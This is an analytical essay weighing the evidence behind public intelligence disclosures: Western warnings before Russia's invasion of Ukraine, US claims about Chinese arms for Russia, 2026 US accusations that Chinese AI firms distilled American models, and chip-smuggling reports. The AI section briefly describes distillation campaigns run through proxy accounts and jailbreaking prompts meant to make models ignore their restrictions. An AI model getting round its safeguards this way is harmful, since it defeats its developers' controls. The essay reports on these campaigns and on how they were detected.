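The invasion showed that the main US and British warning was correct, but not that publishing it did any good. The two governments wanted to stop Russia from invading, deprive it of an excuse, persuade doubtful allies and prepare Ukraine. The evidence that publication helped is much stronger for some of these aims than for others.

Researchers have little direct evidence of what the warnings achieved. Nilsson, writing for a NATO research centre in Riga, reviewed recent English-language journal articles and press reports, in what he says was not a systematic review. He concludes that the releases failed to deter Russia but gave Western governments and publics a common understanding of the war. A second study from 2025 compared Ukraine with Iraq and with Israel's war against Hamas, in which Israel published far less, and reached almost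 the same conclusion. Both studies relied on published accounts, many of which originated with the officials who ran the campaign, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Deterring the invasion

Boris Johnson told Parliament in January 2022 that releasing intelligence would help achieve "credible deterrence". Russia invaded a month later, so the campaign failed to achieve this aim.

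Western governments combined disclosure with threats of sanctions, negotiations with Moscow and some weapons for Ukraine, and none of it stopped Putin. Huminski thinks that little short of Ukraine's surrender would have. If he is right, the invasion is a poor guide to whether disclosure could deter a less determined government. In the BBC's *Ukraine*, an account of the spies' attempts to prevent the war, someone directly involved recalls that Putin felt he had "a closing window of opportunity". A leader who believes that might respond to a public warning by attacking sooner. Very few people could have called off the attack. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, note that the invasion surprised even some members of the Russian government and armed forces.

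A more modest claim is that the releases delayed or disrupted the invasion. Huminski accepts that they may have stalled parts of the plan. American officials had thought 20 January a likely date for the invasion, and Russia did not invade that day, which would fit a delay. But there are other explanations for the timing. According to Dylan and Maguire, officials told journalists in confidence that China had asked Russia to wait until the Beijing Olympics were over.

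The best evidence that the disclosures did not delay the invasion is the annual report of Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which forecast that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February. They attacked on 24 February, so there is no obvious delay to attribute to the disclosures. The claim of a delay is a guess unless Russian documents turn up that give an earlier date.

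### Denying Russia a pretext

The case for success is stronger here. The fake atrocity film that the State Department had described never appeared, and few Western governments took Russia's stated reasons for the war seriously. Huminski thinks the American warnings may have stopped Russia from carrying out some planned provocations, but he adds that this assumes Russia needed a provocation or was trying to convince the West.

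Both assumptions are doubtful. Separatist leaders claimed that Ukraine was about to attack them, and Putin accused Ukraine of genocide. These pretexts convinced few people in the West, but a pretext meant for Russians at home only had to convince viewers of Russian television. Nilsson goes too far in writing that the disclosures forced Russia to attack without the cover of fabricated pretexts.

Russia's forgeries may have failed partly because they were badly made. Dylan and Maguire call them "shoddy" and say that open-source investigators exposed them quickly, with little help from any government. They also suggest that earlier official warnings had made people more alert to forgeries. Nobody measured these effects at the time, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

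*The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) offers indirect evidence on the question from two sets of survey experiments, one run on the day of the invasion and the other in February 2024. The surveys showed randomly chosen respondents false Russian justifications for the war, along with fact-checks from American political leaders. Some of the false claims reduced support for sanctions and for military aid to Ukraine, and emotionally powerful claims were particularly likely to do so. A film of corpses and weeping mourners would have been that kind of claim, so the American government had good reason to worry about it.

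The other experiments are less encouraging. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024) tested fact-checks in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine in late 2022. Respondents who saw a fact-check were less likely to believe pro-Kremlin claims, mainly in Russia and Ukraine, but they did not change their minds about which side to support. Both studies also tested responses to claims already circulating. The American releases came weeks before the expected lie, and may have worked better or worse than fact-checks.

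Outside the West the campaign had much less effect. Huminski singles out China and India, whose opinions mattered because of their ties with Moscow.

### Uniting the allies

Soon after the invasion, ABC News' *Preemptive, public US strikes winning intelligence war with Russia* credited the disclosures with uniting the West and much of the world. The invasion itself is the obvious alternative explanation, since governments that had distrusted the warnings in January could see for themselves on 24 February that Russia had attacked. Crediting the disclosures with allied unity therefore requires evidence that some allies changed their positions before that date.

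Germany's position did shift a little. In December 2021 its new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, seemed to want a fresh start with Moscow and described Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia, as a private business project. By mid-February, when intelligence releases had become almost daily, he was warning of "serious consequences" and dismissing Russian talk of genocide in the Donbas as "ridiculous". But he would not publicly threaten to cancel the pipeline until Russia recognised the separatist regions. Dylan and Maguire think the published intelligence stirred up parliaments, campaigners and the press, making it harder for Germany and France to keep their old positions. That is plausible, but private briefings, American diplomacy and a visible Russian military buildup were also pushing Scholz in that direction during the same weeks.

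France shows that governments could prepare together without agreeing on what Putin would do. *Blinded by Bias* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) describes how the French foreign minister threatened Russia with "massive strategic consequences" in late 2021, and how French officials helped draft sanctions with the European Union, NATO and the G7. Most of their senior colleagues did not expect a full-scale invasion. Months of warning, much of it private, probably helped allies respond faster once the war began, but how much the public releases added is unknown.

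### Why France and Germany doubted an invasion

French and German officials could see the Russian troops. French military intelligence had followed the build-up since Russia's large exercises in September 2021, but it expected Russia to wait for better weather before any attack. It did not accept that an invasion was coming until the evening before, when allies shared precise intelligence. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said his services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options.

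*Blinded by Bias*, a study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, draws on 44 interviews with senior officials at NATO and in five countries. It blames psychological bias as well as gaps in intelligence for doubts that Russia would invade. Those doubts seemed sensible in Paris, where officials thought Putin could get most of what he wanted from Ukraine through economic pressure, infiltration and political subversion. "We thought that this was the worst way to go for him," a senior French diplomat said of an all-out invasion. The French defence ministry ran wargames with outside specialists on Russia and Ukraine, who considered an invasion on that scale very unlikely and did not believe Russia could install a puppet government in Kyiv.

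The French were right about how much Russia would lose by invading, but wrong to think that Putin saw this too, or that it would stop him. Gustafson and colleagues call this error mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary weighs losses the way you would. The criticism is fair, though easier to make in hindsight.

An unnamed official in Berlin told the *Financial Times* that German intelligence matched the American and British picture but that his government interpreted it slightly differently. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. American officials were saying much the same in public, but they changed their view in mid-February, whereas Kahl was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began. Michaels's *Caught off guard?* records a dispute about who was to blame.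 Critics say the BND failed to give strong warnings, while BND officials say nobody listened to the warnings they gave.

Many people attribute these doubts to Iraq. A senior French officer told Sweijs and colleagues that mistrust from 2003 had made French officials suspicious of American motives. Dylan and Maguire also describe French intelligence as suspicious, partly because the American and British effort was meant to influence France.

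But the memory of Iraq explains less of the doubt about the warnings than it seems to. Most of the senior officials of 2022 had been far from power in 2003, and France's experience with American and British intelligence on terrorism had been good in the two decades since. If the memory of Iraq had been the main cause, the doubters would probably have questioned the evidence, such as the size of the Russian force. Instead, they accepted that evidence and disagreed about Putin's intentions. Ukraine's leaders doubted the warning too, although Ukraine had sent troops to the American-led coalition in Iraq. It is also more comfortable for an official to blame Iraq than to admit having misread Putin.

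The Iraq intelligence failure probably made the Ukraine warnings slightly less credible, because many allies had seen only Washington's conclusions about Putin's intentions and had to take them on trust.

### Preparing Ukraine

Zelensky complained about the campaign at the time. On 28 January 2022 he told foreign reporters that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. He had already asked Biden to "calm down the messaging". Two weeks later he said that panic was the enemy's best friend, and asked anyone with firm proof that Russia would invade on 16 February to share it with Ukraine.

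Zelensky's reluctance to warn Ukrainians openly was partly calculated. In August 2022 he told the *Washington Post* that doing so would have cost the country $7 billion a month, and that Russia would then have conquered it in three days because people would have fled. Nobody can check that estimate, and he had an interest in defending his silence. He also seems to have doubted the warning. When Biden told him that Kyiv was a likely target, he reportedly replied that the Russians were not going to invade.

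Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the Donbas and took the Russian troops north of Kyiv for a diversion. When the invasion began, Russian forces in the north outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to one and surprised them at Hostomel airport outside the capital. The published warnings had named Kyiv as a target, but the Ukrainians did not fully act on them.

Gustafson and colleagues argue that the warning gave Western governments time to equip and train Ukrainian forces. Britain flew in about 2,000 anti-tank missiles in January. But British ministers had secret assessments and could have sent the missiles without publishing anything. MI6 was also working directly with Ukrainian intelligence. Publication may have made arms deliveries easier to justify to voters, but there is little evidence that it prepared Ukraine.

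### The forecast that Kyiv would fall

The agencies correctly identified Putin's plan to invade but were wrong about how the invasion would go. According to *The Covert Colour Line* (Kearns, 2023), American intelligence expected Russian troops to overthrow the Ukrainian government within two weeks. In early February, American officials warned that Kyiv could fall within days. When the war began, the United States offered to help Zelensky leave the capital, but he refused. Russia withdrew from the Kyiv region at the end of March. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency later admitted that his officers had misjudged the Russian army and underestimated Ukraine's ability to defend itself.

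Predicting the invasion and predicting how the war would go needed different evidence. A spy or an intercepted message can reveal an invasion plan because some people already know it. Nobody knew in advance how hard Ukrainians would fight, whether Zelensky would stay or whether Russian supply columns would reach Kyiv. Good access to the Kremlin could even mislead. American officials accurately concluded in October 2021 that Russian planners thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours, but the planners were wrong.

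The Americans also had some contrary evidence. Huminski cites press reports that they had intercepted messages in which Russian officials worried that a large invasion would be costlier than Putin realised.

The mistaken forecast that Kyiv would fall had consequences for policy. A senior French diplomat told Sweijs and colleagues that France had sent Ukraine no weapons before the invasion partly because it did not expect the Ukrainians to be able to resist. A government that believed both American forecasts, that Russia would invade and that Kyiv would fall, could reasonably have decided not to send weapons either, even though the invasion warning by itself was a reason to arm Ukraine.

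### Critics of the redemption story

Many commentators saw the invasion as the moment when Western intelligence recovered from its failure over Iraq. In May 2022 War on the Rocks, an American website on national security, described the campaign of public warnings as an entirely new chapter in the political use of intelligence. Nilsson writes of "a form of redemption", and Gustafson and colleagues say the campaign restored the agencies' reputations.

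Kearns rejects the idea that the Ukraine warnings redeemed the intelligence agencies. He argues that people call intelligence a success when it is useful to policymakers, which is different from being accurate. In his view, the American and French services differed mainly in how much evidence they wanted before warning that something could happen. No analyst knew what Putin was thinking, and the Americans looked better because they were willing to warn earlier. He points out that France was right about the cost of the war. He also thinks talk of redemption has helped the agencies win a role in public messaging, where their statements serve government policy.

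The argument about thresholds is only partly convincing. A service that simply warned more readily might have predicted some sort of Russian attack, but it would not have known that the Russians were aiming for Kyiv, which many specialists thought unlikely. The Americans evidently also had better information. Kearns more convincingly objects to the idea that one correct prediction can restore an agency's reputation. In the same weeks, the same agencies wrongly forecast that Kyiv would fall quickly. The invasion also did not show that the American government would publish caveats and dissents the next time it wanted public support for a policy.

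### The 2023 warnings about Chinese arms

A year after the invasion, the American government used the same method on China. It had already told allies in 2022 that China seemed open to giving Russia military help. On 18 February 2023 Antony Blinken met Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, in Munich and warned him against giving such help. The next day Blinken said on American television that the United States had information that China was considering "lethal support" for Russia, which could include ammunition and weapons.

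A week later, Burns said more precisely that the CIA was confident Chinese leaders were considering sending weapons to Russia, but did not think they had made a final decision and had seen no shipments. The US government did not publish the underlying intelligence. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of spreading false information and pointed out that it was sending weapons to the war itself.

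No large, open deliveries of Chinese shells or missiles followed Blinken's warning. In April 2023 the Chinese foreign minister, Qin Gang, said that China would not sell weapons to either side. Chinese companies did supply Russia with many goods that had both civilian and military uses, and in 2024 American officials described China as the main foreign source of machine tools and microelectronics for Russia's arms factories. That October the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for helping to make long-range attack drones for Russia. It said the drones were complete weapons, developed and built in China with Russian firms. By the Treasury's account, some Chinese companies eventually did roughly what Blinken had warned about, although the Chinese government denied providing arms.

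Chinese leaders may have been about to send Russia weapons and decided against it because the American warning showed them that Washington was watching and would impose sanctions. They may also never have intended to send any, or may have preferred from the start to help with goods that they could call civilian. All three possibilities fit what outsiders saw in 2023.

In April 2023 the *Washington Post* reported on a leaked secret American document, dated a few days after the Munich meeting, that summarised an intercepted Russian intelligence report. According to the Russian report, China had approved deliveries of weapons and wanted to disguise them as civilian goods. American officials said they had still seen no such deliveries. If the report was accurate, China had a plan that the warning could have stopped. But it was a Russian account of a Chinese decision, and Russian officials may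 have been too hopeful or misunderstood what China had offered.

The claim's wording makes it even harder to test. A government can consider something and then do it, drop it or put it off, so nothing China did later could prove Blinken wrong. The warnings about Ukraine were easier to test, but the agencies got credit for them only because deterrence failed. Dylan and Maguire point out that if Putin had backed down, the agencies might have faced a public inquiry into another apparent intelligence failure.

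## The 2026 US accusations against Moonshot and other Chinese AI firms

In 2026 the American government publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models on a large scale. A White House memo in April named no company. In July the official who had signed it accused Moonshot AI in a social media post and said the company had also obtained banned chips. In September three agencies issued an advisory that named six companies. Each time officials published conclusions without the underlying evidence, as they mostly had before the invasion of Ukraine. Some of what they knew may have come from American AI companies rather than from secret intelligence.

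### The April memo

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the memo to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April and shared it on social media. His main claim, quoted in Aaj News' *White House accuses China of industrial-scale theft of AI technology*, was that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which disguise who is asking, and jailbreaking, or wording prompts so that a model ignores its restrictions.

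The British Foreign Office had used almost the same phrase in January 2022 about Russia's plan for a puppet government in Kyiv. The phrase is no easier to interpret here, because it could refer to an intercepted message from a Chinese laboratory or to an American laboratory's list of suspicious accounts.

Kratsios was more careful about what the copying achieved. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), he accepted that the resulting models do not fully replicate the originals and claimed only that they perform comparably on selected tests at lower cost. He also promised that the government would tell American AI companies who was distilling their models and how, help them coordinate, develop good defences with them, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

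Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had already said earlier in the year that Chinese firms were distilling their models on a wide scale. The two companies had named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February, contains more detail than the White House memo. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Many of the exchanges concerned coding, data analysis and the reasoning needed to use software tools. Anthropic based the attribution on data attached to the requests, and in DeepSeek's case it said it had traced accounts to particular researchers. It also noticed someone using Claude to write censorship-safe answers to questions about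 dissidents and party leaders, and inferred that DeepSeek probably wanted the answers for training its own models to avoid such subjects.

This method is plausible and much better than guessing from how similar two models sound. But only Anthropic can inspect its records, and it competes with the firms it accused.

The memo came out the month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing. The day before its release, a House of Representatives committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to list the companies responsible for such copying and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

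China replied on 24 April. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the allegations "groundless" and "deliberate attacks" on the progress of China's AI industry, according to the ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026* (2026). The version from the state news agency Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), used the words "smear and defamation". The reporter who raised the subject had said that the White House was accusing China, but Kratsios had written only of entities based there. He had not named a company or a model, so Beijing had nothing specific to rebut.

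Shortly afterwards, the State Department sent a cable that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name. TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* described the cable as a global warning.

### Kratsios accuses Moonshot

Moonshot, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. K3 is an "open-weight" model, which means anyone can download its parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. It has 2.8 trillion of them. K3 did well in coding and reasoning and was cheap by American standards. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gave its price as $15 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output. Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Claude Fable 5, its most powerful model on general sale.

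On 22 July Kratsios posted on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3. He wrote, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" to steal American technology was unacceptable. Axios thought this distinction might let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting the open-weight models that many American businesses rely on.

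He also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers fitted with GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States bars companies from selling to Chinese firms. The post made four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | How firmly Kratsios put it | Who outside government could check it |
|---|---|---|
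| Moonshot distilled Fable for K3 | As fact | Anthropic, in part, from its records of requests |
| Moonshot acquired servers with GB300 chips | As fact | The supplier, and perhaps Nvidia |
| Moonshot used GB300 chips in Thailand | As fact | Whoever ran the data centre |
| The purpose was to train its models | "likely" | Moonshot, and perhaps the data centre |

Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. In his sentence about the chips, Kratsios identified a product and a country, but no supplier, quantity, date or data centre. A prosecutor in a smuggling case would have had to produce invoices and shipping records.

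The wording was also ambiguous. "Accessed" could mean that Moonshot owned the machines in Thailand or rented time on them, and the servers it "acquired" may or may not have been the same ones. Stan (2026), in *White House*, treated the conduct as a breach of American export rules, but also reported that officials had spent months examining whether a loophole allowed firms to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The law may therefore have been less clear than the accusation implied.

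"Likely" was the only caveat in the sentence, and it applied only to what the chips were for. On the scale that American intelligence analysts use, it means a probability of about 55% to 80%, though Kratsios is a policy adviser and may not have had the scale in mind. He also wrote about Moonshot's "AI models" in general, not K3. Within a day, coverage had dropped the caveat. The headline on Stan's page was that Moonshot "used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3", and Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*, wrote that Moonshot was alleged to have trained K3 on GB300 chips. Journalists had similarly combined neighbouring claims in September 2002, when they read the 45-minute claim together with the passages on missiles.

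### Whether the dates fit

Several AI researchers objected to the accusation the next day, just after Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had called Moonshot's alleged conduct "a heist". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes some who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". They pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so training on it may break a company's terms of use without being theft of intellectual property.

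Another objection, from Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, was that the timelines did not match. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made the same point on X. He joked that since Fable "went public on July 1" and K3 launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness World Record.

Xian had left out Fable's first release. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals on national security grounds, and Fable stayed suspended until the end of the month. DW reported that the government had lifted the restriction and that Anthropic would make the model available again on 1 July. Moonshot therefore released K3 37 days after Fable first appeared, but Fable was available for only about 18 of those days.

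That is still far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but developers seldom use distillation for that. They first train a model on an enormous amount of text, which usually takes months, and then refine it with a much smaller set of worked examples and exercises. Answers from another company's model are most useful at the second stage, and a well-prepared team could collect some and train on them within a few weeks. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers to improve a model that was nearly finished.

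If Fable contributed only at the end, most of K3's ability came from Moonshot's own work or from older models. The objection about dates does not apply to the older models, because Anthropic had been complaining about Moonshot since February.

It is also hard to see how anyone outside Moonshot could establish the full claim in six days. Anthropic's records could show that someone connected with Moonshot had asked Fable a large number of questions, but not what Moonshot did with the answers. Establishing that would take either evidence from inside the company, such as an intercepted message or an informant, or a close comparison of the two models. Outsiders can attempt the comparison because K3's parameters are public, but a resemblance would be weak evidence now that so much text written by Claude is on the internet.

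### Replies from Nvidia and Beijing

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House about policy. According to Stan, he thinks the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. His view does not show whether Moonshot had GB300 servers, and Nvidia profits when more companies can buy its chips.

After American officials talked of investigating Chinese firms and imposing sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CSET notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was common in both countries.

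The ministry argued, in part, that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. This is Lambert's argument applied to the whole industry, and it has the same limit. The same short gaps led officials in Washington to suspect copying.

The charge of a double standard has some basis. The ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used the earlier Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data for a model it released the day before K3. The important difference is that Moonshot publishes its models for others to build on, whereas American companies sell access to theirs on terms that prohibit distillation. That supports a complaint about breach of contract much more than an accusation of theft, particularly from an industry that is facing lawsuits from authors and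 artists over its own training data, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, published the government's most detailed account. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies. It takes the form of a cybersecurity advisory, which agencies normally use to warn organisations about an attack and recommend defences.

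| Company | Period | American models named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude (including Fable 5), Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

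The agencies say the companies, which were barred from buying access directly, got it through resellers and other intermediaries. They spread their requests over many accounts so that no single American company could see the whole pattern. The agencies also list the skills each firm wanted to copy. DeepSeek's list ranges from legal work to creative writing, while the other firms mostly wanted software engineering and step-by-step reasoning.

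The advisory also covers conduct other than distillation. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own internal software. This is an intended use of the tool, though it may have broken Anthropic's rules on who can be a customer.

On Moonshot, the agencies repeated Kratsios's main claim and strengthened it slightly, writing that the company "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They did not explain what "significant" meant or how they knew. They listed improvements to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among Moonshot's aims. Both come later in training, which fits the dates better than the idea that Moonshot copied a whole model. The agencies' summary does not mention GB300 chips or Thailand, so the advisory supported only one part of the July post.

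The government's September report put the total volume for all six companies since late 2024 at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Anthropic's February report had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot alone, so the government's report added little about scale for readers who accepted Anthropic's.

The agencies nevertheless inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "core" of these companies' work, "not merely a supplement". The published numbers neither support nor disprove this. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens would be a tiny fraction, but a small set of very good examples can improve a model out of proportion to the set's size. A useful test would compare a model trained with the American data to the same model trained without it, and only the Chinese companies could run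 it.

### What the agencies wrote about Beijing

The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Here they gave a probability, but they did not state their confidence in the judgement or explain its basis.

The agencies made a fairly weak claim when they said Chinese officials were aware of the practice. By September 2026 the officials had certainly heard the accusations, because they had been denying them since April. The agencies presumably meant that officials knew what the companies were doing at the time, which would still fall short of ordering or paying for it. CyberScoop summarised the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by China's leaders, which is a stronger claim than awareness. Readers who saw only that the American government accused China of stealing AI could easily have imagined even greater involvement by Chinese officials.

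### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The agencies also criticized the $5.6 million figure that DeepSeek had given as the cost of training V3. Investors and politicians had taken it to mean that a Chinese company could match American models for very little money. The agencies called the figure "misleading" because it left out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek had acquired through distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called this passage the sharpest in the advisory.

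The agencies were right that the figure is a poor guide to what the model cost. But DeepSeek had already written, in the technical report they cite, that the sum covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The misleading version came mostly from people who quoted the number without that caveat.

The dates also make it hard to attribute the low cost to distillation. DeepSeek published the cost figure with V3 in December 2024 and released R1, its reasoning model, the next month. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but all of them except some of the GPT-4 models came out after R1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the campaign itself had ended by the agencies' own dates of late 2024 to mid-2025.

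The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released in 2025. If so, most of the copying they describe happened after DeepSeek published its $5.6 million figure, so it could not have reduced the cost of the original model.

Moonshot's list has oddities too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on for free. It also counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana as two models, although the second is Google's nickname for the first. These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew the models well checked the final text, which is surprising if the American companies supplied the data. They do not show that the distillation never happened.

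### The post and the advisory compared

The advisory is much more specific than the post. Kratsios accused one company of copying one model and gave no dates or quantities. The agencies gave time periods, named models and described methods, which let outsiders find errors in the advisory. They could not have checked the April memo this way. A government that publishes details risks being shown to be wrong, and readers can learn something from how accurate the details prove to be.

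Both disclosures had few caveats. Officials stated the distillation as fact each time and used "likely" for other claims, about the purpose of the chips in the July disclosure and about what Beijing knew in the September one. The public was not told whether any analysts disagreed.

The American AI companies are best placed to check the main claim because they hold records of who asked their models what. But each company has only its own records, and a request that comes through a reseller may reveal little about the real customer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a Chinese company can also buy other people's conversations with American models from third parties. This is harder to detect because the Chinese company would never appear in the records.

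Those companies also benefit if people believe them. If the government sanctioned Moonshot or discouraged its customers, Anthropic would lose a competitor that charges less than a third of Fable's price. Proof that Chinese progress depends on copying would also reassure investors who wonder why American models cost so much to build. The accusation also helps the White House explain how Chinese firms have kept up despite export controls. Moonshot, Beijing and the American start-ups that build on cheap Chinese models have reasons to want the claim to be false.

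Such interests would matter less if the government had reached its conclusions independently. It may have, since the NSA could have intercepted messages inside the Chinese companies. But in the April memo, the government promised to share information with American AI companies, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month as the advisory, describes passing intelligence about misuse of Claude to the authorities where appropriate. If the advisory rests mainly on what the companies reported, the names of three agencies on the cover make it seem more authoritative but are not further evidence. Lord Butler's committee made a similar criticism of putting the JIC's name on the Iraq dossier.

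The distillation accusation is still easier to believe than Kratsios's claim about the chips. Two American companies had reported distillation before the government did, one of them had explained how it identified the firms responsible, and the technique is so useful that it would be surprising if no Chinese firm had tried it. Moonshot probably used Claude's answers in some of its models, but it remains unproven that it used enough of Fable's to explain K3. The public has seen no evidence to judge the claim about GB300 servers.

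### What followed

Most of the practical consequences fell on American companies. In the advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that they watch for unusual accounts and patterns of use, share information with each other and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Altering answers could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected, and they would have no way of knowing it had happened.

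US officials mainly threatened the Chinese firms. After Kratsios's post, they spoke of an investigation into Moonshot and of possible sanctions. Washington was also pursuing talks on AI with Beijing, and it decided against blacklisting DeepSeek, although the agencies accused that company of the longest-running campaign. China's commerce ministry had promised "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese companies. By 18 September, ten days after the advisory, Martindale had reported a Chinese warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain the country's AI models.

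## Leaks and indictments about smuggled Nvidia chips

Michael Kratsios claimed on the record that Moonshot had used GB300 chips in Thailand, but he gave no evidence. Most of what the public knows about chip diversion came from anonymous officials, who told reporters what they suspected, and from prosecutors, who filed charges in court. Neither the leaks nor the charges are strategic declassification in the strict sense, because the officials left their intelligence classified and the prosecutors relied on messages, business records and camera footage that a court can examine.

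### Megaspeed

In October 2025 The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* described a US Commerce Department investigation into whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was helping Chinese companies get round export controls.

Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company, 7Road, in 2023. In the year to June 2025, its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion. Most of it came from Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of the Chinese technology firm Inspur. The Commerce Department had put Inspur on its Entity List for supporting the Chinese military, which meant Inspur needed a licence to receive controlled American goods. Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it was an American company. The address on Speedmatrix's shipping records was a dilapidated shopfront outside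 Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign over the door.

Reporters found all this in trade and company records that others can look up. Anonymous sources also described an inspection in September 2024, when an official from the Commerce Department's export control bureau visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. Three people familiar with the visit said officials were worried because Nvidia equipment there was still in boxes. Some companies show such stock to inspectors and then ship it elsewhere. The same people said American officials suspected some of the chips had gone to China but lacked conclusive evidence. Most of the official statements about Moonshot included no caveat as candid as this.

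ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), which reprints much of the article, includes the denials. Megaspeed said it complied with all export laws. Nvidia said its staff had visited the company several times, most recently that week, and had "found no evidence of diversion". Singapore's police confirmed on the record that they were investigating Megaspeed under local law, but did not say why.

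Megaspeed also appeared to be renting computing power over the internet to customers in China. This was not necessarily illegal, and Chinese companies can train models this way without smuggled chips. The evidence for remote use was stronger than the evidence for smuggling, but a reader could easily have taken the whole article to be about smuggling.

The trade records, like the satellite pictures of Russian troops in 2021, could not show intentions. Outsiders could see what hardware had arrived in Malaysia, but not what its owners planned to do with it. Another year of research did not settle the matter. In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, put Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025, but wrote only that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

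### The allegations about Alice Huang

Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was Megaspeed's managing director for its first eight months and had left the company by October 2025. She knew Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but is not related to him. In October and November 2026, news reports linked her, and chip smuggling in general, to Chinese intelligence.

| Claim | Who made it | Support made public | Denied or unproven |
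|---|---|---|---|
| She worked with Chinese intelligence and spied on Jensen Huang | Unnamed US officials | Their accounts, including of surveillance | Beijing denies it |
| About $3.6 billion of Chinese government money passed through companies linked to her family or associates | Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm | Confidential analysis, with a newspaper's own review of company filings | Whether the military used the resulting computing power |
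| President Trump was warned about her | People with knowledge of US intelligence | Their accounts | Trump denies it |
| China's Ministry of State Security ran a unit to obtain chips | Unnamed officials from Asia, Europe and the US | Their accounts and an article by the minister | Which shipments, if any, the unit arranged |

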